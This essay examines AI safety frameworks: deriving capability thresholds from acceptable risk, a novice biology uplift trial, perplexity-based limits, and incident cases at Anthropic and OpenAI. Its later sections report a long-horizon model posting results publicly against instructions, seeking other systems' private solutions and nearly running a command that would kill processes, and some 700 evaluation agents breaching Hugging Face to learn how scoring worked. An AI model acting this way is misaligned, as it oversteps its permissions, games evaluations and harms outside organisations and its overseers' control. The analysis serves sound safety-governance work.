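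An AI company could run such an experiment fairly cheaply by planting flaws in a safety case. If reviewers find 6 of 10 planted flaws and 3 real ones, and real flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones, the case probably contained 5 real flaws, 2 of which remain undiscovered. Real flaws may well be harder to find, so the estimate is more likely too low than too high. It would still support a stated level of confidence better than the author's own impression, which is subject to the same bias as the argument.

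Leveson would go further and prefer prescriptive rules to individual arguments. But she means rules "based on historical precedent", and the most serious AI risks have hardly any. Confirmation bias can also affect where a company sets its capability thresholds. Tracy White, an engineer who replied to Leveson on the mailing list, described colleagues from prescriptive industries whose whole safety case was that they had completed the required tasks, without explaining why those tasks were sufficient. This also creates false confidence, which is harder to detect because there is no argument to examine.

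The sceptics' points therefore favour plain rules mainly where engineers have long experience, such as in protecting a model's weights from theft. For new dangers, they are stronger reasons to improve review than to rely on plain rules. If people argue most selectively just before a launch, a company should also not let a favourable argument override a limit it set earlier, so a safety case could add restrictions to the framework but not remove any. Offshore oil regulators already combine fixed rules with safety cases, following the recommendation of Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform disaster. The drawback for an AI company is that a badly chosen threshold would sometimes hold back a safe model until the company openly revised the rule.

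## Whether a threshold can be shown to be low enough

A capability threshold that is too low holds back safe models, while one that is too high lets dangerous models through even when the developer follows its own rules. To show that its threshold is low enough, a developer must say how much risk it accepts (its risk threshold) and work out what level of capability would push the risk above that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) outlines a way to do this by modelling how the system could lead to harm. When the paper was written, developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was.

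### From an acceptable risk to a test score

Written out in full, the derivation has about six steps:

1. Choose the acceptable risk, as the likelihood of a given harm over a given period.
2. Describe the threat, including who would attack, by what means, and where the system would help them.
3. Estimate how many such attackers there are and how likely each is to succeed without the system.
4. Estimate how much the system would raise that chance.
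5. Find the level of ability at which the added risk reaches the limit.
6. Lower the threshold by a margin, because tests can miss abilities and users will get more out of the system after release.

All the numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. A developer accepts at most an added 1 in 10 million chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Ten groups are seriously trying to carry one out, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of succeeding unaided, so the risk without the system is about one in a million. If the system multiplies each group's chance by a factor *f*, the added risk per year is about

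10 × 10⁻⁷ × (*f* − 1) = 10⁻⁶ × (*f* − 1).

To keep this at or below 10⁻⁷, *f* can be no higher than 1.1, so the system can make each group at most 10% more likely to succeed. A factor of 1.4 adds 4 × 10⁻⁷, four times the limit.

This calculation leaves out safeguards because a capability threshold marks the point at which the developer has to add them. It can still be used to work out how effective they would need to be. With a factor of 1.4, bringing the added risk back down to the limit would require safeguards that stop at least three quarters of the groups from getting the system's help. The developer could then test its safeguards against that figure, whereas "sufficiently minimize" gives it no figure to test against.

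To turn a factor of 1.1 into a threshold it can test for, the developer has to find out which test scores correspond to which factors, for instance by running trials with several models. Suppose a model that scores 50% on an automated biology test raises people's success by a factor of 1.05, and one that scores 70% raises it by a factor of 1.2. By linear interpolation, a factor of 1.1 corresponds to a score of about 57%.

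The last step is to add a safety margin. If the trials might have measured only half the true increase, and better tools might double that increase within a year, the measured increase should be no more than a quarter of 10%, or 2.5%. Extending the same line downwards puts the threshold at about 47%. Koessler and colleagues recommend larger margins for more serious and less reversible harms, which suggests an even lower threshold for a biological attack.

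The result is very sensitive to the third step. With a limit of 10⁻⁷ a year, the highest acceptable factor changes as follows:

| Groups trying | Each group's unaided chance per year | Highest acceptable factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1.001 |

Koessler and colleagues think the limit should be stated as an absolute amount of added risk. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much more serious than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Under an absolute limit, the more dangerous the world already is, the smaller the proportional increase a system may cause.

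The system could also lead more people to try. If ten more groups start because the task now looks feasible, and *f* is only 1.1, the total risk rises from 10⁻⁶ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. The added risk is then 12 times the limit, even though the system's help to each group is exactly at the threshold.

No developer can look these inputs up. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from Anthropic, cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes that are active. That is a reason to take capable attackers seriously, but "several" could mean three or ten, and the statement doesn't cover private groups. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's vulnerabilities.

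### Risk limits in other industries

A developer might hope to take at least the acceptable risk from an older industry. Koessler and colleagues collected examples, and the limits turn out to be very far apart:

| Industry | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant per year, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
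| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁴ a year, acceptable at 10⁻⁶ |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁹ a year, acceptable at 10⁻¹¹ |

The two "acceptable" levels for an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000. In the example with ten groups, the British figure would allow a system to double each group's chance of success, while the Swiss figure would allow an increase of only 0.001%, which no experiment could detect. The example's limit of 10⁻⁷ lies between the two, but that does not make it correct.

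Some of the differences reflect what each limit covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 × 10⁻⁶ from each of three dangers in a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 10⁻⁴ for all three together. The total risk allowed stayed about the same, even though the new number is more than three times as large as each old one. Likewise, an AI developer with separate limits for biological attacks and cyberattacks would need to make each stricter than a single limit covering both, to allow the same total risk.

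The period over which risk is measured also matters. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies' planning, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop. A developer that counted only attacks within a year of release would miss some later attacks that its model had helped to start.

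Regulators can also treat large accidents as worse than their death toll alone implies. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/*N*² for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people. An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be 100 times less likely, and the limit for 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁹ a year. If AI could cause disasters much larger than a nuclear accident, a similar rule would require probabilities too small to estimate.

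Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Others looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, and a few weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators, for example, used airlines' revenue to estimate aviation's benefit per death, then applied the ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because its potential benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. But they doubt that company revenue would capture benefits such as fundamental scientific advances, and a developer that estimated those benefits itself would have a strong incentive to overestimate them.

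Greater benefits can justify a higher limit, so this choice directly affects the threshold. US nuclear regulators offer a partial precedent for the rest of the derivation, since they use safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements. However, they can draw on decades of operating experience to estimate a requirement's effect, while AI developers have to rely mostly on models, expert judgement and a few experiments.

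### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best experiments so far, a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. Their tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

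Hong and colleagues' main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show a difference in either direction. At growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though this difference could also have been chance. People with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

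Because few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results with a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This interval is far too wide for the example above. If the factor for a task were also the factor for an attack, the added risk would be about four times the limit at the middle estimate and 16 times the limit at the top of the interval. At the bottom, AI would make attackers less successful. Neither a developer nor a critic could conclude from this whether *f* is above or below 1.1.

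A larger trial would help, but it would need about 18,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate by a factor of 1.1. That figure comes from a standard calculation and assumes a 6.6% success rate in the control group. An easier task, such as growing cells, would still require about 1,000 people per group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

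A study with more participants would still measure success on tasks rather than success in an attack. If an attack required three tasks with independent chances of success, and AI multiplied each chance by 1.4, it would multiply the overall chance by 1.4³, or about 2.7. But tasks may not combine like this. The pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, lower than the estimate for a typical single task. AI help also matters less where people would probably succeed without it, since it can't multiply a 95% chance by more than about 1.05.

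The trial also left out some steps of an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The trial therefore did not measure how much AI would help someone acquire equipment, avoid detection or cause harm with what they made. If AI helped a great deal with one of these, the factor for the whole attack could be much higher than 1.4. If the main obstacle were one that advice cannot remove, such as access to a controlled material, people might fail at that step however well they did in the laboratory.

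The starting points are also very different. About one person in 15 completed the core tasks without AI, while each group in the example has a 1 in 10 million chance of carrying out an attack. There is no particular reason to expect AI to multiply both chances by the same number. The few groups that come close to succeeding may be highly skilled and gain little from a chatbot, or they may lack only the expertise it provides.

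Participants may have got less help from AI than a determined attacker would. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so extra effort alone might not have changed much. Models have also improved since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case.

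The trial is more useful when a developer can defend a looser threshold. Suppose the groups' combined unaided chance is 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, one-twentieth of the figure in the example. The highest acceptable factor is then 3, and the whole interval falls below it. Whether the trial's result supports a claim of safety therefore depends on the estimate of the groups' unaided chance, which a laboratory experiment cannot settle.

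### How developers justify their thresholds now

Developers do not attempt this derivation in their published frameworks. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' policies with the European Union's code of practice for AI. The code calls for companies to justify why their thresholds ensure safety and to add margins for uncertainty. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public framework. OpenAI and Anthropic stated their thresholds in words but did not explain how they chose them. In the version of its framework then in force, Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

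Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The derivation cannot start without a figure for the probability of harm that OpenAI would accept.

Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, a threshold that at least starts from the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes this approach as a possible link between capability thresholds and risk thresholds. But Meta withheld the details of its scenarios for security reasons, understandably, since a precise account of how to carry out an attack might help an attacker. Anthropic shared its list of worrying abilities only with selected organisations. A developer can justify a threshold this way to a reviewer who is cleared to see the details, but readers of the public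 framework have to take the justification on trust.

xAI did publish numbers. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. The Future of Life Institute found that neither number was tied to a particular threat or safeguard. A limit of 1 in 20 may sound strict, but if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would get an answer 64% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the answer would enable, and the number alone does not address this.

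The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds as a compromise. It considers them easier to measure than risk but accepts that they can miss how people will use a system after release. Its brief does not explain how a developer should choose the level of a threshold. Koessler and colleagues agree that developers should mainly rely on capability thresholds for now, but want developers to use risk thresholds when setting capability thresholds.

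Koessler and colleagues do not want the calculation alone to decide the matter either. A company might keep a threshold that its estimates suggest is too high because the ability has large benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. This flexibility is reasonable given how uncertain the inputs are. But a company could use the same reasons to keep any threshold it liked, so its safety case should include the estimate it set aside and explain why it did so.

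#### Anthropic's revised thresholds

When a threshold changes, it is a good time to examine what supports it. Anthropic revised two thresholds in connection with its August 2026 risk report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web. It now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already give significant help but do not meet the new definition.

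The new wording has a plausible rationale. If very few people can design a novel weapon, the greatest danger may come from a system that lets groups without such an expert design one. Making an existing expert somewhat faster might matter much less. In the example, a system that substitutes for an expert greatly increases the number of groups with a real chance of success, while one that only assists experts raises *f* for the groups that already had that chance.

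But a developer would have to show that help short of substitution adds little risk. Suppose, again for illustration, that substitution multiplies attackers' chance of success by 10. With a limit of 10⁻⁷ a year, a threshold at that level would be low enough only if the attackers' combined unaided chance were about 1 in 90 million or less, and in the example it was one in a million. A company that raises a threshold must therefore either have evidence that attackers are rarer or less capable than it thought, or that the help is less useful, or say openly that it accepts more risk.

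*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes Anthropic's threat models for weapons and automated research as less formalised than its model for misalignment. Both revised thresholds fall in these less formalised areas, so outsiders have less of a framework for judging the change. Automated research is especially difficult because a measured speed-up in research would still have to be converted into a likelihood of harm. The Next Web reports that AI has made Anthropic's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that the company's clearest evaluations have saturated. Because those evaluations no longer register gains in ability, the company cannot tell from their scores how much margin remains.

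#### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November 2026 basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* took up the idea eight days later. The company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations.

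To compute a model's log-perplexity, a developer gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability *p* that it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing that token. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens, so a lower value means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on held-out text from its internal codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

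If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the right token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% in the range that OpenAI is watching. Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what models can do. The measure is attractive because developers could use it to tell that new abilities are likely before anyone knows which ones to test for, which they cannot do with a list of specific dangerous abilities.

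Pachocki himself acknowledges several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and near it, smaller gains may bring larger jumps in intelligence. Most seriously for a safety limit, letting a model reason step by step before it answers can greatly increase its abilities without changing its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model's help to attackers rose from a factor of 1.05 to 1.4.

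PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different labs' scores are not directly comparable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own code, which outsiders cannot use to verify them. A shared test text that an independent body kept secret could make scores easier to compare and verify, though developers would have to trust that body with access to their models.

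Even a perfectly comparable score would not establish how much risk a model's abilities create. Koessler and colleagues treat the amount of computing power used in training as a rough early filter, suitable for deciding which models need closer examination but not which are safe. Perplexity should be a better filter because it measures the result of training rather than the computing power used, but it can't determine which models are safe either, since neither measure contains information about attackers, access or safeguards.

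OpenAI has not derived its proposed limits from an acceptable level of risk, and Pachocki gave no value or date for the first limit. Developers would have to meet a monitoring milestone before exceeding that limit. He mentions a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, says the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

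Tying the limit to monitoring makes some sense, because developers can more easily check whether a monitor catches planted misbehaviour than estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A limit before 0.70 would also give them time to improve their monitors before the abilities that OpenAI expects arrive. But it would not show that the models it permits are safe enough. OpenAI's models had already reached about 0.76, and the company described their abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at that point as transformative. A safety case for such a model would still need a separate argument about the harm the model could cause now.

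### Who should set the acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, because people outside the developer would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. Since the developer also receives much of the benefit from a release, it will tend to accept more risk than the public would. Koessler and colleagues would still prefer a limit set by the developer to no limit.

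A developer also cannot work out its fair share of the risk alone. Suppose society accepts an added risk of 10⁻⁷ a year from all advanced AI, and 12 developers divide it equally. Each may add only about 8 × 10⁻⁹, and the highest acceptable factor in the example falls from 1.1 to about 1.008. Equal shares may be too strict, because an attacker who already uses one model may gain little from another. But if every developer treats the whole limit as its own, the total could be up to 12 times what society accepted.

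Competitors' models also complicate the choice of baseline. If a company counts only how much risk its model adds to that of models already available, the added risk may be small even when all the models are dangerous. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include in the baseline the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. A regulator could prevent this by setting the same baseline for every company, such as the risk without any advanced AI.

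Industry statements partly support this. The Frontier Model Forum wants a discussion among everyone involved in building and using AI. OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it does not say how, and it leaves the role of governments open.

Regulators could set the acceptable level of risk and let each developer derive its own capability thresholds, with a safety case to explain the reasoning. Koessler and colleagues mention this arrangement and its main drawback, which is that a regulator needs considerable expertise to check the risk estimates. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Possible remedies are to bring in outside assessors and to have different people estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily adjust their answer to get the desired total.

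A government and a developer know different things, so they could share the work. The developer could state that its threshold is low enough if two conditions hold: the attackers' combined unaided chance of success is below one in a million a year, and its model raises that chance by no more than 10%. An intelligence agency could judge whether the first condition is plausible without revealing what it knows about particular groups. The developer would have to support the second with trials and tests, but the best trial published so far cannot distinguish a 10% increase from none.

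## Whether adherence and safety have come apart in practice

No developer has yet derived its thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, so experience is the other main source of evidence on J, the premise that any system meeting a framework's conditions poses acceptable risk. Several recent cases at Anthropic and OpenAI bear on it, though only one combination of adherence and outcome can refute it:

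| | Risk was acceptable | Risk was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The developer met the framework's conditions | Consistent with J | J is false |
| The developer did not meet them | J is untested, and the conditions may be stricter than necessary | J is untested, and the framework might have prevented the harm |

Placing a case in the table also requires knowing whether the system met the conditions (A). This is often hard to find out, because a company that explains what went wrong does not always explain which of its rules applied at the time.

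### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The LessWrong post on Anthropic's misalignment model quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this as two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. The threshold is an early warning because faster research, though not directly harmful, leaves staff less time to check one model before they use it to build the next.

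Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The review came out of a larger METR investigation, published the same day, 5 November. Over 11 weeks METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data, staff surveys and internal documents, and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's index of its models' combined benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Employees said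 AI helped them dramatically, mostly as an assistant and not yet as an independent researcher. METR also found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

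The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the most specific objection. One of the models in the data, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress accelerated by a factor of only about 1.4. The acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of Anthropic's earlier ones, and it applies to tasks that are easy to grade. However, METR got roughly the original result using different statistical methods and different sets of benchmarks and models, and it says the unpublished evidence made it take that result more seriously.

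Readers cannot check that last point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

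#### How close is close enough

80,000 Hours reports that METR got a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic's statement that the factor was below 2 was therefore correct by about 1.5%, much less than the uncertainty in the measurement. If we take the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 at face value, the true factor for the index has roughly a 40% chance of being above 2.

A developer that waits for its best estimate to reach 2 will, with an unbiased measurement, miss a true doubling about half the time, which is too often for an early warning. With uncertainty of this size, it would have to act at an estimate of about 1.6 to miss only one in ten. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already given estimates in its system cards, the documents that describe its models and their safety tests: at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in one for a Haiku model. A rule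 with a margin would probably have triggered before METR published anything.

The answer also depends on what has to double. The wording that the LessWrong post quotes compares rates of progress, without saying what share of the increase has to come from AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace, which could mean that only AI's contribution counts. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its own factor is 1 + 0.8 × (total factor − 1):

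| Estimate | Total factor | Factor due to AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's reading of the test scores | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private numbers | 1.97 | 1.8 |
| Top of METR's range | 3 | 2.6 |

A total of 2.1 would cross the threshold on the first reading, but on the second it would come to about 1.9 and fall short. Two honest reviewers with the same data could disagree about adherence because they read one sentence differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR, for example, concluded from the investigation and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already, a stronger statement than the one in METR's review.

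Zinner reports that Anthropic has since changed its answer, determining in a 10 November filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what it had observed from current ones. One day earlier, in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the filing concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

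This is a problem for any safety case based on adherence, because such a case covers one system, while a rate of progress is a property of the whole company. A safety case for Mythos 5.2 could correctly claim that the model is below the threshold even though the company that built it is above it. The developer would also need to show that the company's obligations were met, because otherwise the case would omit the most important fact about the company's position.

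If METR's suspicion about July is right, A was false for the August report, and Anthropic took almost four months longer to recognise the crossing than it should have. At double speed, Anthropic would have made about eight months of progress at the old rate in that time. How much the delay matters depends on which of the planned protections were already in place. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic had said after the filing only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish, however, has promised a report on where the company stands relative to its policy and on new security measures.

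The case does not count against J, because J concerns only systems that meet the conditions. It is mildly encouraging about where Anthropic set the threshold, since an early warning should come while risk is still low. METR's finding that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does not yet replace them helps explain how a company could reach the threshold before its models became very dangerous. However, "low" is again a judgement by people who have seen the evidence, not something anyone has observed.

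### A sound conclusion and a doubtful argument

In its October review of the misalignment section of the same risk report, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low, according to a heading by Mowshowitz.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the section's eight claims supported its conclusion, but they had to trust the report's account of the tests and monitoring. Their review criticized the methodology, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but the review was published without redactions. The reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback.

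Anthropic's list of limitations includes four ways the argument could fail: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The first and third would weaken several claims at once. A reviewer might consider all four unlikely and still object that the report does not show that they are.

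METR could reasonably accept the conclusion for reasons outside the document. It had reviewed two earlier Anthropic reports on sabotage risk, and in March it had tested the company's internal monitoring of its AI agents. A reader without that experience has to judge the conclusion by the written argument alone.

Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, a weak argument also means that the developer has not fully adhered to its framework, even if the model is safe, because version 3 requires the argument itself. An older framework might have required a test score below some level, which a developer could have met while explaining its reasoning badly. The case therefore bears mainly on A, and it suggests that someone other than the developer needs to decide whether the requirement has been met when a framework is built around arguments.

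METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR (2026) updated its review to account for them. A company can improve its argument without changing the model, so a better report is not in itself evidence of a safer system.

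### A safeguard that was missing for eleven months

A third Anthropic case is a more ordinary failure of adherence. The company relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in this screening. The Next Web's headline put the affected traffic at 133 million chats by contractors, or about 400,000 a day.

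Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known weapons, though not above low. The expected number of disasters a year is *N* × *p* × *d*, where *p* is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. The gap pushed *p* close to 1 for this traffic, unless other safeguards stopped the attackers. The expected number could still be small because *N* was small, as few of the people a company hires to work on its models are likely to be planning an attack.

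Whether this was a breach depends on whether the policy covered contractors' use as well as customers'. Either way, someone checking adherence during those eleven months could easily have recorded the classifiers as working, since Anthropic believed they were. A list of the safeguards the company had adopted would not have revealed the gap, so evidence for A has to come from the running system, for example from sending prohibited requests through every route people use and confirming that the classifiers block them.

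### OpenAI's long-running model

The OpenAI cases involve harm, or near-harm, before release. In one, staff made limited, monitored use inside the company of a model that OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model behaved in ways the existing evaluations had not captured.

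In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the result only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission, and the model posted it publicly on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on.

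OpenAI paused access. It wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model to keep following instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that looks at the whole session instead of single actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out before it ran. Rating severity by what actually happened can understate such a near miss. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay may go differently from the original.

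OpenAI's account does not mention the Preparedness Framework, the model's level in any tracked area, or whether the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the model. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI had kept internal use of this model limited. The company quite possibly followed every rule that applied.

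That would make the case evidence about one component of J, the claim that tests detect dangerous behaviour, which they failed to do here. It would not refute J as a whole, because a leaked training trick falls far short of the framework's definition of severe harm. The case also gives some support to staged deployment, since OpenAI discovered the problem by first giving the model to a few people and watching what it did.

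### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. On the same day, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it found that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated their behaviour, reasoning and collaboration and published its findings on 26 August. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored rather than at stealing the answers.

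The danger arose during the evaluation, before anyone could use the result to choose safeguards. A developer that tests its models more often and tries harder to draw out their full abilities adheres better to most frameworks, but also creates more opportunities for such an accident. The safety case has to include the risk from testing, which an argument that starts from the finished test results leaves out.

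Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* sets out how OpenAI responded but does not say whether the company had been following its framework in July. There are three possibilities:

1. The framework's security requirements covered the test environment and OpenAI did not meet them. The failure was then one of adherence, and the incident says little about J.
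2. The requirements covered the environment, OpenAI met them, and they were too weak.
3. The framework had no requirement that would have contained a model during a test.

Both the second and the third would count against the framework's adequacy. OpenAI's response is weak evidence for the third. The company wrote new standards for research environments and announced a new version of the framework, but if staff had broken an adequate rule, the obvious remedy would have been to enforce it. The evidence is weak because companies often rewrite a rule after somebody has broken it.

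A similar question arose at Anthropic, whose models breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic attributed incidents of this kind to misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. An incident can involve both, but they affect the safety case differently. A misconfiguration means that staff did not run the test as they intended, which they can correct with better procedures. If the model was also willing to attack real systems when it had the chance, the developer has to revise its claims about alignment as well.

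#### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI first paused all research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited route for this work and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Help Net Security describes tighter isolation of untrusted code, stricter limits on network access, fewer standing privileges and continuous security testing. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused significant costs and delays.

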